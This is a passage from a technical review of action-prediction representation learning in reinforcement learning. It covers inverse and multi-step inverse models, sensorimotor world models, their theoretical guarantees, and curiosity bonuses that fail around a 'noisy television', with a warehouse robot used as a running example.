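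where f_k is the k-th number. Selectivity is 1 when an action changes only that number. The training objective rewards selectivity and also requires a decoder, a network that turns embeddings back into images, to reconstruct the observation. In a toy world where four actions moved a square around, two of the four learned numbers tracked its horizontal position and two its vertical position. An encoder trained only for reconstruction did not separate them.

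Because this encoder has to reconstruct the image, it has an incentive to encode the warehouse screen, even though the screen's flicker would lower the selectivity of everything else. Reconstruction gives it no incentive to encode a load that never moves, because the decoder can draw the load in the same place every time.

### Sensorimotor world models

In June 2026, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, in *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), combined the forward and inverse losses to train a world model, which is a network that predicts the results of actions. Their objective is

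L = L_fwd + λ L_inv,

where λ sets the weight of the inverse loss, here the squared error of the predicted action. Both losses train the encoder. In the method of Pathak and colleagues, Ivashkov and colleagues note, the forward loss trains only the forward model. That earlier method therefore lacks the pressure to delete unpredictable features, even though it uses both kinds of prediction.

The forward loss cannot train a useful encoder on its own, because the forward model can predict perfectly if the encoder gives every observation the same embedding. This failure is called collapse. The inverse loss counteracts it, because with a constant embedding the inverse-dynamics model can do no better than guess the average action.

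Ivashkov and colleagues tested this in a "dot world", where each observation is a small image of a coloured dot and each action moves the dot. When they set λ to 0, every dot position received essentially the same embedding. With the inverse loss restored, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the embeddings. Two directions, matching the dot's two coordinates, accounted for almost all the variation in the 64-dimensional embeddings. A grid of dot positions mapped to a nearly square grid in the embedding.

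They then varied what the actions controlled:

- With two dots under separate control, four directions carried significant variation.
- With two dots that always moved together, two did.
- With one controlled dot and one that moved at random, two did.
- With two separately controlled dots, a pair that moved together and a random dot, six did.

The count matched the number of controllable dimensions each time, so the encoder had dropped the random dots. The paper's explanation agrees with the analysis above. A random dot's position does not help recover the action, and encoding it would increase the forward loss because the dot moves unpredictably.

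In a second experiment, the observation is an image of a triangle that moves and rotates. The encoder trains under three conditions that differ only in which of these changes count as actions. The other changes happen at random. Afterwards, a separate decoder redraws the triangle from its embedding. When the actions include both movement and rotation, the decoder draws a sharp triangle. When they include only movement, it draws a round blur in the right place, because the embedding holds the position but not the orientation. When there are no actions, the embedding collapses and the decoder draws the same average picture every time.

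These are the clearest demonstrations that combining action prediction with a forward loss removes uncontrolled features. But unlike the load, every uncontrolled feature in them moved at random throughout training.

### Planning results and retests

Ivashkov and colleagues also used the embeddings for planning. Given a picture of a goal, a planner tries out sequences of actions in the forward model and picks the one whose predicted final embedding is closest to the goal's embedding. They mainly compared their sensorimotor model with an otherwise similar one that prevents collapse with SIGReg, a penalty that pushes the embeddings towards a bell-shaped distribution in every direction. The two performed about equally on three two-dimensional tasks: moving between two rooms (TwoRoom), positioning a two-jointed arm (Reacher) and pushing a T-shaped block (Push-T). On a task of moving a cube with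 a robot gripper, the sensorimotor model succeeded 84% of the time and the SIGReg model 59%.

Later work makes the cube result look less impressive. Boylan and Hokamp report that random actions succeed on 48% of the cube trials because many trials start close to the goal. Their rerun of the SIGReg model reached 66%, and *CF-JEPA* gives that model's originally published score as 74%. Ivashkov and colleagues' baseline may have scored lower because they gave the forward model a single past embedding, whereas the original used three on this task.

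*CF-JEPA* also reports that success on the cube task stays the same when the scene is completely hidden or when the camera points away from the robot. The robot's controller needs only the embedding of the goal. So a high score on this task is weak evidence that an embedding captures the robot's current surroundings.

The same paper retested the sensorimotor model with coloured rectangles sliding along the edges of the image during both training and testing. With two rectangles, the model still succeeded on 86% of Push-T trials and 98% of TwoRoom trials, but on only 10% of Reacher trials, compared with a published 66% without rectangles. Success fell to 27% on Push-T with 64 rectangles and to 46% on TwoRoom with 32. On Reacher, the embeddings had collapsed to a single direction of variation. *CF-JEPA* suggests that this happened because the arm is thin and takes up too little of the image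 to prevent collapse. If so, the forward loss removed the distractors by removing nearly everything from the embedding, including the arm.

Training is also sensitive to the balance between the losses. Ivashkov and colleagues chose a different λ for each task, from 0.1 to 30, and the value that worked best for TwoRoom caused collapse on Reacher. Boylan and Hokamp trained a similar squared-error model on Reacher three times with one fixed weight. One run reached 68%, while the other two collapsed and scored 11.5% and 13.5%. Their alternative loss trains the inverse-dynamics model to pick out the true action from the other actions in the same training batch. With that loss, all three runs scored between 64% and 70.5%.

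Some features that the agent controls are also poorly represented. In Push-T, the agent can turn the block, but only by pushing it. Ivashkov and colleagues found that a linear formula recovered 66% of the variance in the block's orientation from the sensorimotor model's embeddings and 93% from the SIGReg model's. Boylan and Hokamp found a similar gap and think it may explain why their inverse-loss models did worse than SIGReg at pushing the block. A possible reason for the gap, based on the retention condition, is that the agent's own movement usually reveals the action, so the block's orientation adds little information about it.

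Ivashkov and colleagues list several limits of their work. The method assumes that two consecutive observations reveal the action, which fails when different actions look the same. The encoder receives one frame at a time, so it cannot capture speed. If the recorded policy was biased, the encoder may keep uncontrollable features that happen to correlate with its actions, as with the lamp. It may also discard information that a later task needs, which they consider "a feature rather than a bug". The existing guarantees for multi-step inverse models do not carry over to their method, and they tested it only on simulated tasks of moderate size.

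### Action prediction in language-model agents

Researchers have also begun to use the inverse loss to train language-model agents. *ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to predict an action from the text the environment produced before and after it. The model also learns to predict the next text from the current text and the action. Both losses supplement ordinary reinforcement learning, and their weights shrink during training.

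For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this raised success from 72.8% to 77.4% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, and from 56.8% to 67.0% on WebShop, a simulated online store. On WebShop, success fell further without the inverse loss (to 64.5%) than without the text prediction (to 66.0%). The order was reversed on ALFWorld, where success fell to 73.5% without the inverse loss and to 71.9% without the text prediction. The paper attributes the ALFWorld result to descriptions that already hint at the action.

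EnvRL has no bottleneck between the text and the agent's decisions, so if a description mentions a loose load, those words remain in the model's input when it chooses what to do. EnvRL's forward loss also differs from the sensorimotor model's because its target is the next text, which the model cannot change. An encoder that predicts its own embeddings, by contrast, can make the task easier by leaving out whatever is hard to predict.

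## Looking several steps ahead: what multi-step objectives recover and assume

An embedding can be sufficient to identify every action correctly even if states that are far apart share the same embedding. Lamb and colleagues give an example in which six states, s₁ to s₆, form a ring, and each action moves the agent one place forwards or backwards. Suppose an encoder gives each pair of opposite states (s₁ and s₄, s₂ and s₅, s₃ and s₆) the same embedding. The agent then moves around a ring of three embeddings. A step forwards still looks different from a step backwards, so the inverse loss is zero.

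The warehouse encoder that keeps only the remainder when x is divided by 3 has the same problem, and it can identify moves even at the walls. If the positions run from 0 to 10, the remainder is 0 at the left wall and 1 at the right wall, so an unchanged remainder shows which wall the robot has stepped into. The loss is then zero along the whole track, although positions 1, 4, 7 and 10 share an embedding. The load hangs over position 7, so a robot using this embedding couldn't tell whether it was under the load, even if it knew the load was loose.

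Lamb and colleagues tested a real robot arm that moved between positions on a three-by-three grid, with walls between some of them. An encoder trained on single steps merged the three positions in the middle row, as they had expected from the layout of the walls. A separate network predicted the arm's true position correctly 86.75% of the time from that encoder's embedding, and 99.83% of the time from the embedding learned with their multi-step method.

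### Predicting the first of several actions

That method is AC-State. It trains the encoder as follows:

1. The agent acts, usually at random, and records its observations and actions.
2. The algorithm picks a moment t in the recording and a gap k, between 1 and a maximum K.
3. The encoder turns o_t and o_{t+k} into two codes from a finite list.
4. A second network receives both codes and k, and predicts a_t, the first action of the journey.

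The loss is

L = E[ −log₂ q(a_t | φ(o_t), φ(o_{t+k}), k) ],

and the discrete bottleneck favours encoders that use few codes.

In the warehouse, a gap of two steps is enough to reveal the encoder's fault. From position 1, two steps left end at position 0, because the wall blocks the second step, and two steps right end at position 3. Positions 0 and 3 have the same remainder, so the encoder gives both paths the same pair of codes. If the robot moves at random and the remainder goes from 1 to 0 over two steps, the first step was to the left one time in five. The codes therefore leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the first step, while the true positions would leave none. The encoder can lower its loss by separating positions it had merged.

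AC-State predicts only the first action of a route, so the later actions need not be random. This helps when random exploration makes little progress, as in one maze where a third of the available actions sent the agent back to its starting point. Lamb and colleagues had the agent build a map from its learned codes and plan routes to places it had rarely visited. Each route began with one random action for the encoder to predict. The agent reached all 68 positions within 25,000 steps. With three other kinds of encoder, it reached between 20 and 25 positions.

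### The guarantee and its assumptions

Given unlimited data and perfect training, AC-State is supposed to find exactly the endogenous state s, with no part of the exogenous state e. The proof combines the earlier result that keeping e does not improve the prediction with an argument that merging two different values of s would make some prediction worse. This argument uses a third state from which the agent reaches one value or the other depending on its first action. If the encoder has merged the two values, the predictor can't determine which action the agent took.

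The theorem requires all of the following:

- **Factorised transitions.** The state splits into s and e, which evolve separately, and each observation is enough to determine both.
- **Deterministic controllable dynamics.** The same action in the same s always has the same result. Wheels that sometimes slip would violate this.
- **A finite number of endogenous states.** This excludes continuous positions, and makes an arm with many joints impractical.
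- **Bounded diameter.** The agent can get from any value of s to any other in at most D steps, and K is at least D.
- **Coverage.** The recorded policy tries every action in every value of s, and its choices do not depend on e. A random policy meets both conditions.

Together, these assumptions exclude most obstacles that the agent cannot move. Lamb and colleagues intend s to include an obstacle that blocks a robot arm. But if the arm cannot move the obstacle, no sequence of actions leads from a state with the obstacle to a state without it, so the diameter is unbounded. If the obstacle comes and goes at random, the dynamics of s are not deterministic. An obstacle on a fixed timetable, such as a gate that opens every third step, can satisfy both conditions. AC-State may well encode other obstacles in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

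The theorem also covers only observations that have some chance of appearing in the training data, which leaves out the first image of a loose load.

AC-State grew out of an earlier algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), from Efroni and colleagues. PPE restarts the agent from almost the same state many times and tries out fixed sequences of actions, called paths. A classifier then tries to guess from the final observation which path the agent followed. From position 5 in the warehouse, left-then-right and right-then-left both end at position 5, so the classifier cannot separate them and PPE drops one. What remains is one path to each reachable state. The number of samples PPE needs is at most of order

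(SA)² H log(|F| / δ),

where S is the number of endogenous states, A the number of actions, H the length of each run, |F| the number of classifiers under consideration and δ the allowed chance of failure. The number of exogenous states does not appear, so a million possible screen patterns do not add to the bound directly. AC-State has no such bound on the data it needs, but it can learn from one continuous recording, without restarts.

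### Horizons that are too short

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found a gap in the proof for AC-State. The proof needs a third state from which the agent can reach both of the merged states in exactly the same number of steps. It assumes that D steps are always enough, but they are not.

One of their examples works like a shuttle on a one-way circuit with five stops, numbered 0 to 4. At stop 0, the shuttle either continues to stop 1 or takes a shortcut to stop 3. Everywhere else, both actions move it to the next stop. It can get from any stop to any other within four steps. But if it starts at stop 0, seven is the smallest number of steps after which it could be at either stop 1 or stop 2. It could have gone around twice by the shortcut and then on to stop 1, or made one full circuit and gone on to stop 2. In simulations, AC-State failed at every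 horizon up to six. Levine and colleagues prove that if any number of steps is enough, 2D² + D steps are, and that some environments need about D²/2.

In other environments, no horizon is long enough. For example, a robot might leave its depot on either a left or a right loop, each with a near stop and a far stop, and return after three steps. The robot is always at a near stop one step after leaving and at a far stop after two. Because the predictor receives k as an input, it can recover the first action from just the loop the robot is on. The smallest encoder therefore needs only three codes, for depot, left and right. These codes make poor states for planning, because the step after "left" may lead to "left" again or to the depot, depending on which stop the robot is at.

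Levine and colleagues fix this by adding a forward loss,

E[ −log₂ g(φ(o′) | φ(o), a) ],

where g is the probability that a forward model gives to the next code. This loss can reach zero only if the current code and the action together determine the next code, so the encoder has to separate the near stop from the far one. They prove that, with a long enough horizon, any encoder that minimises both losses is correct. In a maze they designed to be periodic, their method, ACDF, learned a usable encoder in 19 of 20 runs, while AC-State did so in 1 of 20. Both succeeded in all 20 runs on an ordinary maze. On the shuttle's circuit, the forward loss made even a one-step horizon sufficient.

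The ring of six states is itself periodic, so looking further ahead does not separate its opposite states. Every move takes the agent from an odd-numbered state to an even-numbered one, or back, so s₁ and s₄ can never both be reachable from the same state in the same number of steps. ACDF would merge them too, since the resulting ring of three is perfectly predictable. This merge is correct by the definitions of Levine and colleagues, because the alternation between odd and even happens whatever the agent does and therefore belongs in e.

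An action that let the agent stay where it was would break this rhythm. In the warehouse, the walls break it because the robot sometimes steps into one and doesn't move. Levine and colleagues note that AC-State should work with a horizon of D if even one state can lead back to itself, and they call its failures "edge cases" in this sense. They add that many real environments do not let an agent stay in place forever.

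### When one image is not enough

All these results assume that a single observation reveals the state, but one camera frame doesn't show how fast a robot is moving. Wu, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Multi-Step Inverse Models for Representation Learning to Finite-Memory POMDPs*, extend the method to cases where a short run of observations is enough. (A POMDP is a decision process that the agent observes only partially.)

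Giving the encoder the entire history undermines the training. A history that runs up to time t + k includes the observation just after the first action, so the network can solve the easy one-step problem and store the answer. If the history also includes past actions, the network can copy out the action it is supposed to predict and reach zero loss without learning anything about the state.

Wu and colleagues instead use two encoders. One receives a short window of observations and actions ending at time t, and the other receives a window starting at t + k. Neither receives the steps in between. Only the first encoder is used after training, since a robot can't observe its future. They show that this version recovers the full endogenous state if both windows are long enough to reveal it. They still assume deterministic dynamics and bounded diameter.

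### Seeing a wall from a distance

Predicting the first action becomes harder as the gap grows. If the warehouse robot takes ten random steps without meeting a wall and ends up two places to the right, it took six steps right and four left. The probability that its first step was to the right is then only 0.6, so the start and end positions give very little information about the first action.

Multi-step objectives give the encoder only a weak incentive to represent distant obstacles. Suppose an agent drives forward or waits with equal probability, and a parked vehicle stands in its lane in half of the recordings. If the vehicle is directly ahead, encoding it lowers the one-step loss by 0.19 bits. With one empty space between them, encoding the vehicle does not change the one-step loss, because the first move is never blocked. It does lower the two-step loss, but only by 0.012 bits, about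 a fifteenth of the one-step reduction for a vehicle directly ahead. The longer horizon therefore rewards representing the vehicle earlier, but only slightly.

Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, take a different route, which they call action-bisimulation. They first train a one-step encoder, ψ, by action prediction, with a penalty that keeps its embeddings small. They then define a distance between any two states:

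d(s₁, s₂) = (1 − c) ‖ψ(s₁) − ψ(s₂)‖₁ + c · E_a[ W₁(P(· | s₁, a), P(· | s₂, a)) ].

The first term measures how differently ψ represents the two states now. The second measures how far apart their next states are, averaged over all actions. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, which pairs up the possible next states as closely as possible and averages d over the pairs. If each action has only one possible result, W₁ is just d between the two next states. Because d is defined in terms of itself, it also includes differences further in the future, which count for less at a rate set by c, a number between 0 and 1. A second encoder, φ, learns embeddings of states whose distances match d.

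Suppose two scenes are identical except that one contains a barrier. Suppose also that c = 0.8, the agent has two actions, and ψ differs by 1 between the scenes when the agent is next to the barrier and by 0 otherwise. Next to the barrier, the first term contributes 0.2. One step further back, the agent has an even chance of moving up to the barrier, which contributes 0.2 × 0.8 × ½ = 0.08. Two steps back, the direct approach contributes 0.032. Less direct routes add to these figures, but a distant barrier still changes the embedding less than a near one.

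Rudolph and colleagues found this pattern in trained encoders by adding one obstacle at a time around the agent. The one-step encoder responded only to obstacles right beside the agent. The action-bisimulation encoder also responded to obstacles further away, though less strongly.

The embeddings then served as a starting point for learning three tasks. In Nav2D, an agent crosses a 15-by-15 grid with randomly placed obstacles. In Pointmaze, it moves a point through a simulated maze, and in Habitat, it navigates realistic scans of buildings. Agents that started from action-bisimulation learned from less experience than the others, but their final scores were close to those of agents that started from the one-step encoder. The table also includes an encoder trained with a multi-step inverse loss. Higher scores are better.

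| Task | Action-bisimulation | One-step inverse | Multi-step inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nav2D | −14.3 | −12.6 | −49.4 |
| Pointmaze | −30.8 | −29.7 | −127.9 |
| Habitat | 0.775 | 0.772 | 0.737 |

The advantage in learning speed grew when Rudolph and colleagues put video clips behind the Pointmaze scene. The multi-step inverse encoder placed scenes with similar backgrounds close together, which the theory would not predict for random actions and unlimited data. They suspect that the similarity between successive video frames caused this.

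Action-bisimulation inherits the blind spots of ψ. Rudolph and colleagues give the example of a screen that shows the agent's last action in one corner. An encoder could predict every action from that corner alone, without encoding the agent's position.

### What a longer horizon adds for hazards

In another test by Rudolph and colleagues, the agent could not leave a corridor but could see obstacles outside it. Changing those obstacles hardly affected the embedding, which responded almost only to places the agent could reach. This is useful for navigation, but the embedding would be just as insensitive to a hazard outside that later broke into the corridor, like the truck beyond the freeway divider.

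In the warehouse, whether a multi-step objective encodes the load depends on what the load did in the training data. If it sometimes came down and blocked the track at position 7, robots that set off from position 5 would end up in different places depending on the load, so action-bisimulation would encode it before the robot reached it. If the load only swung loose and never touched a randomly moving robot, encoding it would not improve the prediction of the first action for any k, just as it would not for a single step.

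The one exception is when the recorded actions depended on the hazard. Suppose the careful operator from the earlier example always stepped left on seeing a loose load, and otherwise moved at random. If the robot is back where it started after two steps, its start and end positions don't show whether it went left or right first. A loose load at the start would show that it went left, so encoding whether the load is loose lowers the two-step loss, though not the one-step loss. But AC-State's guarantee does not cover such data, because it requires the operator to ignore everything exogenous.

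The experiments with distractors do not test for this kind of loss. Lamb and colleagues filmed their robot arm for six hours among flashing lights, a television and people moving in the background, all of which they counted as distractions. When a decoder redrew the scene from the embedding, the arm was in the right place and the television and lights were blank. This was a success by the experiment's standard, but if people never get in the arm's way during training, nothing leads the encoder to represent them, and the embedding might not show when someone is about to step into the arm's path.

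Theoretical work that includes danger can leave out external hazards. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), which studies how agents learn by imitating experts, constructs an exogenous block process with two safe actions and one unsafe action that leads to a bad state. The exogenous part is a string of random bits that never changes and doesn't affect the outcome. All the danger comes from the agent's choice, so an embedding of s alone can represent it.

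### Where the theory stands in 2026

The exact guarantees still apply mainly to small environments with finitely many endogenous states and deterministic or nearly deterministic dynamics. Levine and colleagues cite work that allows random dynamics, but it deals with runs whose dynamics depend on the time step. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (2024) addresses learning from one unbroken recording when the exogenous part quickly becomes nearly independent of its starting state.

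Recent training methods do not meet these conditions. AC-State's guarantees do not apply to the sensorimotor world model of Ivashkov and colleagues, for example, because that model uses continuous states and actions, predicts single steps and places no limit on the number of distinct embeddings. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) instead predicts every action in a sequence from the first and last embeddings. This is meant to keep unstable directions in the embedding, where a small disturbance grows, such as the tilt of a balanced pole. However, the first and last embeddings do not always determine the whole sequence. In the warehouse, moving left then right has the same start and end as moving right then left.

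*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) applies the exogenous block model to a new problem, studying systems that have to infer actions from video because nobody recorded the actions.

The most favourable bounds, such as PPE's, do not depend directly on the number of exogenous states, because those states have no bearing on the task. When uncontrollable features do matter to the task, an agent loses reward while learning about them. Maran and colleagues prove that, in their setting, no algorithm can in general avoid a loss that depends on the number of uncontrollable states.

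## Removing distractors from novelty scores: the noisy television

The guarantees for multi-step methods let an agent ignore exogenous features when its task does not depend on them. Designers have wanted this most for exploration. Many tasks give a reward only after a long series of correct actions, and an agent that moves at random may never earn it. Designers therefore add a bonus for novelty or surprise:

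r = r_task + β · r_bonus,

where β sets the weight of the bonus. A common bonus is the error of a forward model. The agent predicts its next observation and receives more the further off it was. As it gets to know a place, its predictions improve and the bonus there shrinks, so it moves on.

The standard example of how this goes wrong is the noisy television, which Pathak and colleagues credit to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An agent facing a screen of white noise can never predict the next picture, so the bonus never shrinks and the agent may watch indefinitely. A better forward model would not help. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that even with a perfect model, the average bonus equals the entropy of what happens next, so the agent seeks out the most random thing it can find.

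Suppose the warehouse robot can wait as well as step left or right, and can see the screen only from position 3. Each random pixel adds 0.25 to the squared error, as before, so the whole screen adds 5. Once the robot has learned how it moves, the error is 0 everywhere else on the track, so the robot will wait at position 3.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, trace the failure to a mismatch between surprise and useful information. They define the value of information as the extra reward an ideal learner could expect to earn because of what it has observed. Finding that a stretch of maze is empty has positive value because the learner can then search elsewhere, while watching the television has none, however surprising it is.

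### Measuring surprise in an embedding

Pathak and colleagues' answer, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, measures the surprise in an inverse-dynamics embedding. The encoder φ learns by action prediction, a forward model g predicts the next embedding, and the bonus is

r_bonus = (η/2) ‖g(φ(o), a) − φ(o′)‖²,

where η is a scaling factor. If φ keeps the warehouse robot's position and drops the screen, the bonus at position 3 fades like the bonus everywhere else.

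They tested this in a navigation task from the video game Doom. The agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms, starting about 270 steps away by the best route, and received no reward until it reached the vest. White noise filled a fixed region covering 40% of every image. The agent with the embedding still achieved a perfect score. A version that predicted raw pixels did much worse, although it had solved the same task without the noise.

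The noise in this test was present wherever the agent went, so it could mask the useful part of the bonus but could not draw the agent to a particular place the way a noisy television can.

Burda and colleagues compared four kinds of features across a much larger set of environments, including 48 Atari games. They tested raw pixels, inverse-dynamics features, features from a network with fixed random weights, and features from a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images and reconstruct them. They judged each kind by whether it was compact, sufficient and stable. Compact features are few and leave out irrelevant detail, sufficient features contain everything important, and stable features do not change during training.

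| Features | Compact? | Sufficient? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random network | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Variational autoencoder | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse dynamics | Yes | Maybe | No |

Burda and colleagues give inverse dynamics a "maybe" and warn that its features may fail to represent important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. This is an early statement of the concern that such features can hide external dangers.

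The agents in this comparison never saw the game score during training. They still outscored an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games with inverse-dynamics features and in 70% with random features. Inverse dynamics beat random features in only 55% of the games. Raw pixels did badly throughout. Using some embedding therefore clearly helped, but training it to predict actions added only a small benefit. Burda and colleagues suggest that Atari images are simple enough for a random network to preserve what matters. They also saw no noisy-television effect in the games, so these results hardly test the main advantage of action prediction.

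Learned features did seem to carry over better to new scenes. After training on one level of Super Mario Bros., agents with either kind of features learned faster on a second level that looked similar. Only the agents with inverse-dynamics features benefited on a third level, where the colours changed from day to night.

### When the agent holds the remote control

Burda and colleagues produced the television problem in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, with a reward only in the last. When the maze had no television, agents given a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach the reward every time, while agents without the bonus never found it. The team then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Agents using either random or inverse-dynamics features learned drastically more slowly, though some eventually reached the reward consistently.

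An inverse-dynamics embedding fails here because the noise now identifies an action. Suppose the warehouse screen stays still until the robot presses a button, which redraws all 20 pixels at random. The robot chooses equally often between stepping left, stepping right, waiting and pressing. Away from the walls, the change in its position identifies a step left or right, but waiting and pressing don't move it. An embedding of position alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty on half of all time steps, an average loss of 0.5 bits. Including the screen in the embedding removes almost all of this loss, since a changed picture means that the robot pressed the button. Including only five of the 20 pixels would remove about 90%.

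The inverse loss therefore favors an encoder that keeps at least part of the screen. If the encoder keeps five pixels, every press produces a squared error of 1.25, however long the robot trains, while the error for walking and waiting falls to zero. Like the die in the earlier example, the screen is controllable but unpredictable, and action prediction can filter out only noise that the agent does not cause.

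Hou, An and Du (2025) make the same distinction in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. They call a television that is already on "state noise" and one that the agent switches on "action-triggered noise".

### Never Give Up

A prediction-error bonus has a second weakness, unrelated to noise. Once the agent has learned a place, the bonus there disappears, so the agent has no reason to return even if the place leads somewhere new. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues designed the Never Give Up agent to keep exploring. Its bonus multiplies a novelty score based on nearest neighbours within one episode (one run of the game) by a second score that covers the agent's whole lifetime.

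The episodic part uses a memory that is empty at the start of each episode. At every step:

1. The encoder φ, trained by action prediction, turns the observation into an embedding.
2. The agent finds the k nearest embeddings z₁, …, z_k in the memory.
3. It computes the episodic bonus from their distances.
4. It adds the new embedding to the memory.

The bonus is

r_episodic = 1 / ( √( Σᵢ K(φ(o), zᵢ) ) + c ), with K(x, y) = ε / ( d²(x, y)/d_m² + ε ).

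Here d is the ordinary distance between two embeddings, d_m² is a running average of the squared distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, and c and ε are both 0.001. The similarity K is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones, so the sum is a soft count of earlier visits. The formula follows older exploration methods that give a reward of 1/√n for the n-th visit to a state. The algorithm also treats very close embeddings as identical and gives no reward when the total similarity exceeds a set maximum.

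With k = 10, an embedding identical to all ten neighbours receives a bonus of about 0.32. One at the typical distance d_m from all ten receives about 9.9, roughly thirty times as much. If the embedding encoded what the warehouse screen shows, a robot standing still would keep receiving large bonuses, because its current embedding would usually be far from its earlier ones.

The lifelong part uses random network distillation. A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a vector, and a second network learns to predict that vector. The prediction error is small for familiar kinds of observation and larger for unfamiliar ones. The agent rescales the error to

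α = 1 + (error − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the error. The complete bonus is

r_bonus = r_episodic · min{ max{α, 1}, 5 }.

The multiplier therefore stays between 1 and 5. It can increase the episodic bonus for unfamiliar observations but never reduces it for familiar ones, so the agent always has some reason to revisit places in a new episode.

The random network receives the raw observation, so the lifelong part doesn't filter out distractors, but the multiplication limits their effect. A robot standing in front of the screen with ten identical embeddings in memory earns at most 5 × 0.32 = 1.6, even if every picture is new to the random network. A new place earns about 9.9 even with the smallest multiplier. Similarly, if a load swings loose and the embedding omits it, its first appearance can raise the bonus by at most a factor of five, and that bonus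 is already low if the robot is somewhere familiar.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested the filter in a Random Disco Maze, where every piece of wall changes to a random colour at each step. Each episode uses a new maze and ends if the agent touches a wall. With the learned embedding, the agent followed each branch as far as it could before turning back. With an untrained random embedding, or with random network distillation alone, agents learned to avoid the walls but then moved back and forth between two positions, because the changing colours made every moment look new.

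On Atari, the full agent averaged 8,400 points in *Pitfall!*, where no earlier algorithm had scored above zero without demonstrations or hand-made features. The lifelong part had mixed effects. In versions with a single exploration policy, it raised the average in *Montezuma's Revenge* from 3,000 to 8,700, but in *Pitfall!* the average was 9,400 with it and 15,200 without. The *Pitfall!* comparison is uncertain because the 15,200 average comes from three runs that varied widely. One explanation the team offers is that an on-screen timer makes a single room look like many different rooms.

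Another is that agents trained with random network distillation tend to keep "interacting with danger" instead of moving on, and *Pitfall!* is full of dangers. Burda and colleagues saw the opposite behaviour in other games. They hid the end of each episode from their agents, so death was an ordinary transition. The agents still learned to avoid it, because dying sent them back to an opening scene they could already predict. In both cases the bonus depended on novelty, so it protected the agent only when death led to something predictable.

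Two other methods also compute their bonuses from inverse-dynamics embeddings. In RIDE, by Raileanu and Rocktäschel, the bonus is the distance that an action moves the embedding, divided by the square root of the number of times the agent has visited the resulting state in that episode. E3B gives a larger bonus to embeddings in directions that earlier states in the episode have covered little.

### Exploring despite action-triggered noise

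Most of these methods still fail when the agent holds the remote control, meaning that the noise depends on its actions. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) tested seven bonuses with this kind of noise added to observations in MiniGrid, a set of small worlds with rooms, keys and doors. Success rates for the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, random network distillation and E3B all fell to nearly zero. The comparison may somewhat disadvantage E3B, which relies on long real episodes, because all the agents learned from short imagined ones. Only Plan2Explore and CIG itself continued to succeed throughout training, and both measure disagreement among several forward models.

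A bonus based on disagreement between models works because they all learn to predict the same average picture for a random channel, so the bonus for pressing the button fades. But in Young's two-region example, the models would also have agreed about the second region, so the same bonus would have given the agent almost no reason to go there, even though it had the most to learn there.

Another approach is to estimate the noise and subtract it. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, train one network to predict both the next observation and the variance of each part of it. The bonus is the average over all D parts:

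r_bonus = (1/D) Σⱼ [ (oⱼ′ − ôⱼ′)² − η σ̂ⱼ² ],

where ôⱼ′ is the prediction, σ̂ⱼ² the predicted variance, and η the weight of the correction. With η = 1, each pixel of the warehouse screen contributes 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 on average once the network has learned its variance. In MiniGrid with an action-triggered television, agents with this bonus explored widely, while agents with an ordinary prediction-error bonus did not. The two did about equally well without the television.

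Hou and colleagues instead reward improvement in the forward model's predictions. Their bonus is the logarithm of the prediction error expected from the model's previous version minus the logarithm of the current version's error. The model doesn't get better at predicting random pictures, so they produce no bonus on average. Pathak and colleagues had considered rewarding learning progress in 2017, but wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it. Hou and colleagues report that their agents visited more of a noisy three-dimensional maze and scored higher on noisy Atari games than agents with earlier bonuses. They still describe exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

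Lidayan and colleagues change how the bonus adds up over time. They choose a potential Φ, a number that depends on everything the agent has seen so far, and add a bonus of γΦ(now) − Φ(before) at each step. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. They prove that if Φ never falls and has an upper limit, any policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal for the real reward alone. For example, if γ = 0.99 and Φ has reached its limit of 100, the bonus is −1 at every further step whatever the agent does, so watching television has no advantage. The agent may still waste time in front of the screen before Φ reaches its limit.

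These fixes (disagreement, noise estimates and learning progress) don't depend on removing what the agent cannot control, so they could all work on an observation that still includes the load.

### Splitting the embedding

The strongest recent evidence that separating out uncontrollable features helps under distraction comes from planning. A planner like the one in the sensorimotor world model compares embeddings by distance, as a novelty score does, so distractors in the embedding can upset both. *CF-JEPA* (October 2026) divides the embedding into a controllable part of 128 numbers and an uncontrollable part of 64. Four losses shape it:

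- A forward loss applies to both parts, but only the controllable part's forward model receives the action.
- An inverse loss requires the controllable part to reveal the action.
- An adversarial loss does the reverse for the uncontrollable part. A network tries to predict the action from it, and training changes the encoder so that the network fails.
- SIGReg, the penalty that spreads embeddings out, prevents collapse.

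The planner then uses only the controllable part. The table compares the success rates of the split model, the sensorimotor model (which has an inverse loss but no split), and a model that relies on SIGReg alone. The distractors are the sliding rectangles from the retest described earlier.

| Task | Distractors | SIGReg alone | Inverse loss, no split | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | None | 86% | 66% | 61% |
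| Reacher | Two | 7% | 10% | 48% |
| Push-T | None | 96% | 83% | 78% |
| Push-T | Two | 1% | 86% | 87% |
| Cube | None | 74% | 84% | 81% |
| Cube | Two | 42% | 84% | 85% |
| TwoRoom | None | 87% | 99% | 95% |
| TwoRoom | Two | 33% | 98% | 95% |

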